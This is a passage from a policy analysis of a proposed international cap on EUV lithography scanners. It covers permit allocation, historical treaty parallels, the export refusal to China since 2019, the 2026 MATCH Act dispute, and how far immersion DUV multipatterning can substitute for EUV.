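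An auction would send scanners to the companies that could earn most from them. TrendForce reports that TSMC charges $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer. At 20 passes per wafer, one scanner can support about 29,600 wafers a year, or almost $890 million in sales. If a fifth of that were left after all other costs, a chipmaker could pay $890 million for a permit and recover the money in five years. Selling twenty permits a year at that price would raise nearly $18 billion, over 100 times the IAEA's verification budget. If ASML ran the auction and kept the proceeds, it would profit greatly from the cap. Shilov reports that TSMC is already unhappy about much smaller price increases. Buyers of phone and computer chips would lose most from an auction.

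With tradable permits, governments would give them out and let the recipients sell them. The scanners might end up in the same fabs as under an auction, but the first recipients would keep the money from selling the permits. If the parties froze shares and allowed trading, Taiwan's ten permits would be worth about $9 billion a year. If they started from equal quotas, China could sell its four for about $3.6 billion. A large chipmaker might buy permits to keep a competitor small, so the agreement would need to make unused permits expire or limit how many one company could hold.

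### Conditions on the buyer's conduct

Governments could also choose buyers by their conduct, as Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant in 2026. They would require buyers of ASML's most advanced scanners to respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab. Replying in Bits&Chips, van Gerven agrees that their concerns are justified and that governments are not preparing adequately for AI's risks, but thinks only international agreements can work.

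The Terafab case supports van Gerven. According to Prior, Tesla is talking to Intel about making its AI chips if Terafab falls behind, and 张 reports that Tesla already plans to have TSMC and Samsung make its next AI chip. If ASML refused to supply Terafab, Tesla could still get chips from three companies that own EUV scanners. To prevent this, ASML would have to impose conditions on its customers' customers, including most of the world's large technology companies.

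A purely Dutch rule would also put the Netherlands in conflict with Washington. The US government owns 9.9 per cent of Intel, Terafab's partner, according to *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte* in the opinion magazine Wynia's Week, and the scanners' light sources come from California. Dutch opinion is divided too. The magazine opposes shunning Musk, but some ASML employees objected when the company invited him to speak at an internal conference, NL Times reported in *ASML invites Elon Musk to internal tech event, prompting employee backlash* (2026).

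Conditions on buyers would work better if they were part of an international agreement and inspectors could check them. For example, a buyer could be required to admit inspectors, keep a sealed pass counter on each machine and report which companies it prints chips for. Checking whether a buyer was developing AI "democratically" would require a political judgement, which its competitors' governments would be tempted to influence.

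### The naval and ozone treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 divided battleships and battlecruisers among five powers by total tonnage. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits roughly followed the existing balance of power, so the treaty resembled a freeze on shares with a replacement rule. The parties also agreed to stop building these ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

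Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer near home. The treaty stopped an expensive battleship race, but it set no total for cruisers, and the naval powers soon competed to build those instead. A further treaty in 1930 limited American, British and Japanese cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

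China's position would be worse than Japan's was under the Washington Naval Treaty, because Japan still had a strong navy at 60 per cent of a rival's fleet, while China would have no scanners. The cruiser race that followed the treaty also shows the risk of limiting one type of machine while leaving the next best type unrestricted.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt more successfully with countries that had started late. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer. Each country had separate allowances for production and consumption, with consumption defined as

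$$C = P + I - E$$

where P is production, I is imports and E is exports. Industrial countries had to freeze consumption at its 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer. For China, with about 1.1 billion people, this left room to grow to 330,000 tonnes a year, around a third of the world's output at the time.

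China still did not join at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help developing countries switch. The fund started with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. The protocol also restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls.

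Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later measurements showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. Scanners could not be detected this way because they leave no comparable trace in the air.

Separate limits on production and consumption would be useful for scanners. The Netherlands could be allowed to produce 20 a year and export them all, while the receiving countries shared the 20 as consumption. A freeze would set two limits of zero for China, one on scanners it might buy and one on scanners it might build, and the parties could relax either one separately.

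The ozone treaty succeeded partly because chemical companies could develop affordable substitutes for CFCs, which helped countries comply. A substitute for EUV would instead undermine the cap, because countries want to limit the chips as well as the machines that make them.

### Why China might refuse

China has no declared EUV scanners and cannot buy any under Dutch export controls, so a cap would take away nothing it has now and would restrain its rivals. A cap of 20 new scanners a year from 2029 would hold the world's total at about 580 at the end of 2030, instead of 760. This would benefit China considerably, but China would not have to sign anything to get that benefit if the cap covered only ASML's deliveries.

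The other parties would want China's signature mainly to limit the scanners it might build itself. That is also the best reason for China to refuse. China has no scanners now because of other countries' policy, which could change or which Chinese engineers could overcome. If Beijing signed, it would commit itself to having none and give up the chance to change that. Twenty home-built scanners would be only about 3 per cent of the world's total, but if they worked as well as ASML's, they could process almost 600,000 wafers a year, compared with none today.

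Chinese leaders may also think that waiting favors them. Fouquet has warned that tighter controls will push China to develop competing tools, and the state newspaper Global Times reported his warning approvingly in *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). ASML has a commercial interest in saying this because it wants to keep selling to China, but if Chinese leaders believe it, they are unlikely to sign a permanent freeze while their own industry is catching up.

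### What the other countries could offer

The simplest offer is a guaranteed supply of chips. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea could set aside 118,000 wafers a year, the output of four scanners, for Chinese customers without sending a machine to China. Dassen has argued that if China cannot expand its chipmaking, production will move elsewhere because the demand remains. Beijing would object that a foreign government could stop the deliveries overnight. Suppliers could ease this fear by keeping a year's worth of chips in China, but that reserve would also help China if it decided to break the agreement. Washington would probably refuse to include AI chips, the chips China is likely to want most.

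A second possibility is supervised capacity, in which ASML could install four scanners in a fab on Chinese territory, with foreign engineers to run them and permanent inspectors to count the passes. If China seized the fab and ASML withdrew, the scanners could still process about 118,000 wafers as their output declined over two years. Chinese engineers could also take the machines apart and learn from them, which might matter more than the wafers. Beijing might find it humiliating to have foreigners control a factory on its soil. Putting the fab in a third country such as Singapore would reduce both problems, but China would again depend on foreign deliveries.

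The other countries could also match China's restraint by accepting no new scanners and limiting the rated capacity of those they have. They would give up nearly $18 billion a year at the permit price estimated above. This would stop the gap from growing but would not close it, since they would keep more than 500 scanners. China could reasonably object to forgoing new scanners on those terms.

China would find an allocation of zero easier to accept if it had an expiry date. The parties could agree to a ten-year freeze, after which China would receive a share of new scanners or regain the right to build its own. But China could spend the ten years preparing factories and suppliers, then start production on the day the freeze ended. The parties could forbid work on prototypes, but a laboratory would be much harder to monitor than a fab full of 180-tonne machines.

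Money alone is unlikely to persuade China. The $3.6 billion a year it could earn by selling four permits is small compared with the 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) that a single Chinese state-backed chip fund raised in 2024. A guaranteed chip supply combined with a ten-year freeze for everyone seems more promising than supervised capacity, because it carries no risk of losing a scanner. What China would demand in return would depend mostly on when it expected to have a working EUV scanner of its own. If that were three years away, China would lose seven years of production to a ten-year freeze, but if it were fifteen years away, the freeze would do little more than delay its research.

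## The refusal of EUV exports to China since 2019

China has faced a cap of zero on EUV scanners since 2019. The Netherlands imposed it by withholding an export licence, under American pressure and without China's consent. It is the only such cap that any government has enforced, so it is the best available evidence of how far a cap holds back chipmaking and how the excluded country responds.

### How the refusal began

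SMIC ordered its scanner in 2018 for about $120 million and expected delivery in early 2019. EUV scanners were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on goods with military uses. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence, which the government granted in 2018.

Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration first looked for a way to block the sale directly. It could control a foreign-made machine bound for China if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, but a Commerce Department audit found that ASML's scanner fell below that threshold. Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch government, which Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied. In July 2019, American officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had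 expired at the end of June, and the Netherlands did not renew it. ASML has never received another licence to ship an EUV scanner to China.

### From EUV to older scanners

The refusal covered only EUV, so Chinese fabs kept buying immersion DUV scanners and used multipatterning to print finer features with them. Governments responded by widening the controls.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The US puts SMIC on a trade blacklist and presumes against licences for equipment needed only at 10 nanometres and below |
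| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips, and American equipment and staff for advanced Chinese fabs |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners |
| October 2023 | The US extends its own controls to the older NXT:1970i and 1980i when they are bound for advanced fabs |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over licensing of those two models |
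| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of chipmaking equipment |

The American rules of October 2022 covered fabs making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. They also barred Americans from helping such fabs without a licence, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

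The Dutch rules of 2023 applied to immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better. They used overlay as the dividing line because accurate alignment makes multipatterning practical. The government announced its plan in March, the rules took effect in September, and ASML could still ship some machines under existing licences until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was filling older orders, but the long notice period gave Chinese fabs time to stock up.

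### The MATCH Act of 2026

American lawmakers now want to stop depending on Dutch cooperation. The MATCH Act would make allies choose between adopting American controls and having Washington impose them. A House member introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senators from both parties introduced their own version on 13 April.

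The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese fabs it covers. From the day it became law, officials would also have to press allies to refuse exports of that equipment to China and to refuse supplies and servicing to the listed fabs. If an ally had not complied after 150 days, a deadline that could be extended once by 90 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment.

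The bill would remove the obstacle that Washington met in 2019, the 25 per cent threshold for American content. Any American content would bring a foreign machine under US control, as would a single chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. ASML's scanners would clearly be covered because their light sources come from San Diego.

The Senate bill would require a licence for servicing at the listed fabs and direct officials to refuse it, which amounts to a ban. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a milder text offered in April, defines servicing broadly to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice. It would give allies 240 days, require a licence for servicing without directing officials to refuse it, and expire after five years. It would also treat Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment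 as restricted facilities, so Western suppliers could not sell them parts. Both texts exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate.

By early December 2026 the act was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had kept the 150-day deadline but softened the ban on servicing, so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

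The act would change little for EUV scanners, which China already cannot buy. It would mainly affect immersion DUV scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original bill as a countrywide ban on exports of DUV lithography systems to China.

### Dutch, European and Chinese objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. In November its foreign ministry called controls that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the MATCH Act might stop ASML doing any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called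 the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also insisted that nothing was leaking through Europe's existing controls. Zeiss warned that the act could disrupt supply chains.

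European companies could also lose a lot of money. A full ban on servicing in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to Dassen's estimate in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That would be almost €5 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

Beijing objects that Washington is using domestic law to make other countries join its campaign against Chinese industry. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a commentary in the state-run People's Daily Online, cites Chinese regulations from April 2026 that allow countermeasures against such foreign laws. If the act passes, ASML could therefore face American penalties for servicing a Chinese fab and Chinese penalties for refusing.

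### What Chinese fabs can make

The world's EUV scanners can make roughly 186 million passes a year, none of them in China. China therefore makes almost no leading-edge chips, apart from whatever SMIC can make on its newest process with immersion DUV scanners.

SMIC has fallen years behind TSMC, which began 7-nanometre production in 2018. The consultancy TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and a more complex one in a Huawei phone a year later. In December 2025 TechInsights examined another Huawei phone and found that SMIC had improved its process, but that it still fell short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC had been using since 2020. By then TSMC was starting 2-nanometre production.

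The refusal of EUV cannot explain the whole delay. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so SMIC's four-year lag at that node must have other causes, such as less experience. The effect of the refusal should appear at the next node, 5 nanometres. TSMC took two years to go from 7 to 5 nanometres, and at that pace SMIC would have reached 5 nanometres in 2024. By the end of 2025 it was at least a year late, and this delay will keep growing as long as SMIC has no EUV. American controls on other equipment began in 2022, so they probably caused some of the delay too.

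Estimates of AI chip production vary more, partly because they count different things. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best processor, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the chips Huawei produced would have about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. His forecast leaves out other Chinese designers as well as Google, Amazon and AMD, so China's share of the world total is probably similar.

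Some of Huawei's chips were made outside China. Intermediaries obtained an estimated two to three million processor dies from TSMC for Huawei before TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuit, and each 910C contains two. Counting these processors as Chinese output would overstate SMIC's capability.

### How much of the gap is due to EUV

If Huawei makes 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, the gap is 25-fold. A rough calculation can split that gap into differences in the power of each processor and the number of processors.

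Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell processor, performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the 910C performs about 800 trillion. Both contain two large dies, and Nvidia gets about three times as much computing power from each processor. The remaining factor of about eight comes from Nvidia making more processors.

The lack of EUV accounts for part of both factors. A finer process fits more transistors on each die, although some of the threefold advantage comes from Nvidia's better designs. Multipatterning also ruins some chips and takes more scanner time. If it halved the number of working chips SMIC could make, the lack of EUV would explain at most a sixfold gap (3 × 2), and other causes would explain a further fourfold gap. In that case, even if China had plenty of EUV scanners, without other improvements it would still make only about a quarter as much AI computing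 power as Nvidia.

Even that may overstate what EUV would have done for China in 2026, because memory was probably the tighter limit, and extra EUV scanners for logic chips would not have removed it. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about two million stacks of HBM in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that would supply about 250,000 processors, less than half of Huawei's reported target. Huawei could make more only by using old stocks of HBM or finding another supplier.

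The memory shortage has little to do with EUV. Micron made HBM3E, a more advanced type than CXMT was trying to make, from DRAM that it printed without EUV. CXMT's difficulties more likely come from its limited experience and from controls on the other equipment needed to make and stack the chips.

| Control | Probable effect on Chinese AI computing power |
|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Weaker processors and fewer working ones per wafer; up to sixfold in total |
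| High-bandwidth memory | Probably the tightest limit on the number of finished processors in 2026 |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Slower growth in both memory and logic production |
| Finished AI chips | Fewer chips to buy abroad, but a larger home market for Huawei |

These effects cannot be added up. If China solved its memory problem, the lack of EUV would immediately matter more. Restricting chip sales can also work against the other controls, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and that money helps pay for better production.

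### Does refusal backfire?

Supporters of the controls argue that the refusal has kept China years behind, while critics argue that it has pushed China to build an industry that will end the West's leverage. Both could be right, since a policy can both delay a competitor and make it try harder.

SMIC's slow progress is the best evidence that the refusal has delayed China. It has had money, engineers and a government determined to succeed, yet it spent more than three years trying to improve on 7 nanometres without catching up with TSMC's 2020 process. McGuire's forecast suggests the gap in AI computing power is also widening. But SMIC still makes millions of chips with immersion scanners it already owns, so Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went too far in claiming that without the controlled tools "China can't make their own chips".

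The critics can point to a December 2025 Reuters report that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity, with exceptions where none was available. Before the controls, a Chinese fab had little reason to risk its yields on an unproven local machine. Now it may have no alternative, which gives local toolmakers customers, income and a chance to find their machines' faults. Another Reuters report that month said Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV source and scanner, though the machine had not yet made working chips.

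ASML makes the same argument, with the commercial interest noted earlier. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that Dassen applied it to the MATCH Act in October 2026. Fouquet said the same day that Chinese demand for equipment remains strong, which suggests that local scanners are not yet good enough to replace ASML's. But if so, cutting off ASML's DUV machines would give the makers of local scanners a captive market.

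Whether the refusal backfired depends largely on what China would have done without it. China had been funding lithography research through a national programme since 2008 and set up its first large state chip fund in 2014, so it would probably have tried to build an EUV scanner anyway. But it might have spent less, and its chipmakers would have had little interest in a prototype while they could order a proven machine from ASML. The evidence that the refusal made the Chinese effort larger is therefore quite good. There is much less evidence that it will bring forward a Chinese scanner by enough to make up for the years China spent without one.

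How long the leverage lasts also depends on how good a Chinese scanner must be to end it. The House text covers equipment that China cannot make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate bill counts a Chinese machine as comparable only if chipmakers outside China would be just as willing to use it. By that standard, ASML could keep its lead for many years after China's first working EUV scanner. For a cap on the world's capacity, the leverage would end much earlier, because a government that badly wants advanced chips can accept a slow, unreliable and expensive scanner.

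### How an agreed cap would differ

The refusal shows that a limit imposed on the supplier can last. ASML produces its EUV scanners in one country, so a single licensing office could enforce the ban, and successive governments in Washington and The Hague have kept it. After seven years, nobody has publicly proved that an EUV scanner reached China. This is encouraging for a delivery cap, which would use the same licensing system to limit shipments to every country.

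A ban is easier to check than a limit on use. Nobody had to count wafer passes, read a sealed counter or enter a Chinese fab to enforce the refusal, so it provides no evidence that a capacity cap would work. The dispute of June 2026 showed that compliance with even a limit of zero can be hard to prove without inspections.

The refusal also limited only one country. The rest of the world went from a few dozen EUV scanners to more than 300, so China had to catch up with competitors who were moving further ahead. An agreed cap would hold those competitors back too, which might make catching up feel less urgent to the Chinese government. But a worldwide shortage of advanced chips would make a home-built scanner more valuable. The record since 2019 cannot show which effect would be stronger.

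China made no promises under the refusal, so it remained free to develop its own EUV scanner, buy DUV machines and obtain chips through intermediaries, and it did all three. Under an agreement, it would have to give up at least some of these options in return for benefits it did not receive under the refusal. China's behaviour under a ban is poor evidence of how well it would keep an agreement it had accepted, but does show which loopholes the agreement would have to close.

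The dispute over the MATCH Act suggests that the rules of a cap would be hard to change later. The Netherlands has kept its ban on EUV exports throughout, but it strongly resists letting Washington decide what else to control. A cap would face the same problem whenever new technology made its original terms too loose, so the parties would need to agree at the start on how to add a type of machine or tighten a limit. They would also have to keep the notice period short, because buyers can stockpile machines before a change takes effect. IO+ reports that CXMT and another Chinese memory maker, YMTC, already have enough DUV scanners stockpiled for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to affect them.

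If Washington used the act to refuse servicing licences, it would provide evidence of how long a fab can keep its scanners running without ASML, which the EUV refusal could not test. IO+ expects yields to start falling within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. EUV scanners need more maintenance than DUV machines and would probably fail sooner. Negotiators could use the results from Chinese fabs to judge whether withdrawing service would stop a country that broke a cap, or only give it a year or more to prepare.

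## Whether the cap must cover immersion DUV scanners

Chinese fabs kept making 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using immersion DUV scanners. A worldwide cap on EUV would give TSMC, Samsung and Intel a reason to do the same, so the parties would have to decide whether to cap immersion scanners too. That decision depends on how well the older machines can replace EUV and whether inspectors could keep track of so many.

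### How several exposures replace one

An immersion scanner can print lines that repeat every 76 nanometres, according to Chen, in *Stochastic Effects Blur the Resolution Limit of EUV Lithography*. The finest wiring in a 5-nanometre chip repeats about every 30. A fab can close part of that gap with self-aligned double patterning, the method that turns the sides of each printed line into two new lines:

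1. The scanner prints temporary lines that repeat every 80 nanometres.
2. Another machine coats them with a thin film, which covers their tops, their sides and the gaps between them.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down, removing the film everywhere except on the sides.
4. The fab dissolves the temporary lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, and they repeat every 40 nanometres.
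5. The scanner prints a "cut" pattern, and an etch removes the walls wherever the circuit needs a break.
6. A last etch transfers the pattern into the layer below.

For quadruple patterning, the fab repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new temporary lines. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) conclude in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC makes the silicon ridges of its newest transistors this way, starting with lines 128 nanometres apart and ending with ridges 32 nanometres apart.

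One exposure defines all those lines, but the cuts need separate exposures. Each cut has to remove one wall and miss its neighbours, so a fab often has to spread the cuts over several masks. Chen, in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, describes a Chinese patent for a method that needs three masks in total for a layer, if designers keep the line breaks far enough apart. A Shanghai group's 2023 design for a 5-nanometre process needed up to six masks on some layers.

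Every extra exposure adds an alignment error. If each exposure typically lands within 1.5 nanometres of its target, two will typically be misplaced relative to each other by about 2.1 nanometres (1.5 times the square root of two), which is 13 per cent of a 16-nanometre gap. Self-aligned patterning avoids this error for the lines but not for the cuts, and it makes line widths depend on film thickness. In SMIC's finest wiring, Ahmad and Wagner measured widths that alternate between 21.5 and 24 nanometres. The added coating, etching and cleaning steps also increase the risk that particles or other defects will ruin a chip.

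### What the substitution costs

Suppose a 5-nanometre-class chip has 14 layers that a fab would normally print with one EUV pass each, and that immersion scanners need an average of four exposures to print each one. An EUV scanner makes 75 passes an hour, as Patel estimates, and an immersion scanner makes 150, about half the rating of the models China mostly buys. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 per cent. Suppose also that the extra cost is 45 per cent per wafer, that the EUV fab has a yield of 70 per cent, and that each wafer holds 80 large AI chips.

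| | With EUV | With immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for the 14 layers | 14 | 56 |
| Scanner time per wafer | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Relative cost of a wafer | 1 | 1.45 |
| Working chips per wafer | 56 | 16 |
| Scanner time per working chip | 12 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Relative cost of a working chip | 1 | 5.1 |

The substitute requires less spending on scanners than EUV does. The American Enterprise Institute values about 90 immersion scanners at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $67 million each. Over ten years of use, that is about $6 a pass, compared with about $50 for a $300 million EUV scanner. The 56 immersion passes would therefore cost about $320 in scanner purchases, and the 14 EUV passes about $710. The substitute's wafers cost more because of all the other processing, and its chips cost more mostly because so few of them work.

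That makes the penalty very sensitive to yield. For yield to fall from 70 to 20 per cent, each of the 42 extra exposures, with its associated steps, would have to ruin about 3 per cent of the chips. If SMIC's engineers reduced that loss to 1 per cent, the yield would be 46 per cent and a working chip would cost 2.2 times, rather than five times, as much as with EUV.

The number of exposures could also be higher. Chen's *Chinese roadmap visualizes 5nm w/o EUV, post-FinFET starting at 3nm* estimates that the Shanghai group's design would need about 80 masks for its multipatterned layers alone, which would take 32 minutes of scanner time per wafer.

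### What SMIC and Huawei have achieved

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which went on sale in late 2025, is made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes N+3 as an improved 7-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner cut the chip open, examined it under an electron microscope and found 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of N6, a mature TSMC process that uses EUV. SMIC needed quadruple patterning for its finest wiring, while the wiring in N6 is spaced widely enough for double patterning.

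Density alone, however, makes the Kirin 9030 look better than it is. Apple's low-power processor core does 20 per cent more work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better design, and some from its use of a newer TSMC process.

Nobody outside SMIC and its customers appears to have reliable yield figures. The 20 per cent estimate dates from March 2025, before N+3 chips were on sale. A TechInsights analyst quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* expected "significant yield challenges" with N+3 but gave no number. Nor do sales of phone processors show that SMIC can make AI chips efficiently. A simple model of yield is

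$$Y = e^{-A \cdot D}$$

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If an AI chip of 660 square millimetres has a yield of 20 per cent, the same process would give a yield of 71 per cent for the Kirin 9030, which measures about 140. SMIC could run a healthy phone business with a process that wastes four out of five AI chips.

Huawei's volumes are a little better documented. The American Enterprise Institute cites reports that Huawei shipped 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025, most of them with silicon made by TSMC, and that it wants 1.6 million dies in 2026. As Huawei uses up its stock of TSMC dies, SMIC and other Chinese fabs will have to print more. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that Huawei has brought forward its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, by nine months to early 2027, but a faster design schedule is weak evidence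 of how many chips SMIC can print.

Meeting the 2026 target would take few immersion scanners. According to the American Enterprise Institute, about a dozen layers of a 7-nanometre chip need two to four exposures each. If the average is three and another 24 layers need one immersion pass each, a wafer needs 60 passes. At a yield of 20 per cent, 1.6 million dies would require 100,000 wafers and 6 million passes, about what five immersion scanners can make in a year. China has hundreds of these scanners, though most are used for memory and older chips. Its output of AI chips must therefore depend mainly on yield, high-bandwidth memory and other equipment, so stopping new deliveries of immersion scanners would not reduce it for some time.

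### Where immersion DUV stops being practical

Low and colleagues put the limit at 7 nanometres and say that China cannot effectively pursue finer nodes without EUV. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, puts it slightly further on. He reports that China is approaching the 5-nanometre class, but that experts doubt whether going beyond it would make economic sense. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could go further still, and estimate the density of two processes that it has not announced:

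| Process | Million transistors per square millimetre | Comparable process |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 (in production) | 113 | TSMC N6 |
| SMIC N+4 (hypothetical) | 138 | TSMC N5 |
| SMIC N+5 (hypothetical) | 164 | Intel 18A, high-performance version |

N+4 would need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer, and N+5 would have to move the power wiring to the back of the chip. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible by itself, but they expect the difficulties to accumulate and N+5 to cost far more than the processes it would match in density.

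Much of this disagreement is about what "practical" means. A commercial chipmaker would stop when a rival could sell the same chip for less. SMIC can continue well past that point because it has government backing and customers who cannot buy from TSMC. The comparison with EUV also changes at the finest dimensions. In his article on the SiCarrier patent, Chen points out that wiring that repeats every 28 nanometres is difficult to make with a single EUV exposure. He argues that if a fab would need several EUV exposures, three immersion exposures could be the better choice. However, he considers only a single layer, and a chip has many layers whose errors add up.

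SMIC may not be trying to shrink its wiring as fast as possible. Chen, in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, concludes that one of the company's patent applications is meant to give designers more freedom through looser wiring, not to increase density. Huawei plans to make up for the lower density by stacking layers of transistors.

Even a cheap 7-nanometre AI chip would be a poor replacement for a 3-nanometre one. Patel puts Nvidia's Rubin at about 5,000 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, six times as many as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The gap in real use is probably wider, because each task has to be split across more of the less powerful chips, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. By Patel's figures, it moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one between nearby chips, and about a tenth of one between racks. He still thinks companies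 could go back to making AI chips at 7 nanometres if there were a severe enough shortage, and a cap on EUV could cause one.

### How many immersion scanners there are

Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. This figure probably covers only immersion models, since ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. ASML's 2024 sales included 129 immersion scanners, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 90 of them went to China. It uses a 70 per cent Chinese share of sales from CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), so the two publications are not independent evidence.

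The total in China is higher than 180, mainly because that figure covers only four years of imports. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) covers a report that counts 343 immersion machines, including 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that 350 are in operation.

There appears to be no public count of immersion DUV scanners worldwide. If ASML has sold an average of 60 to 80 a year for two decades, and 95 per cent are still in use, there are between 1,100 and 1,500. The midpoint, 1,300, would be about four times the number of EUV scanners.

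The NXT:1970i and 1980i series and all newer models matter most. The NXT:2000i and its successors align layers more accurately, but the older 1980i series is good enough for 7-nanometre production and still reaches some Chinese buyers. Ball (2025) told Congress that the same immersion machines can make both 28-nanometre chips, which the controls do not restrict, and 7-nanometre chips, which the controls are meant to prevent.

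### The case for covering them

CNAS argues that China can make up for weaker chips by making more of them. The weaker chips would use more electricity, but China is adding new energy sources ten times faster than the United States. CNAS therefore wants to ban sales of immersion scanners to the whole country. The American Enterprise Institute agrees and would define the banned machines by measurable properties such as overlay, because buyers can declare a harmless purpose and then upgrade the machines.

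There is good evidence that a scanner's declared purpose is a poor guide to how it will be used. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers. The United States had restricted the building that made advanced chips, but the other could import equipment for making older chips. A wafer could cross to the unrestricted building, be processed on a scanner there and return. Patel and colleagues conclude that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country.

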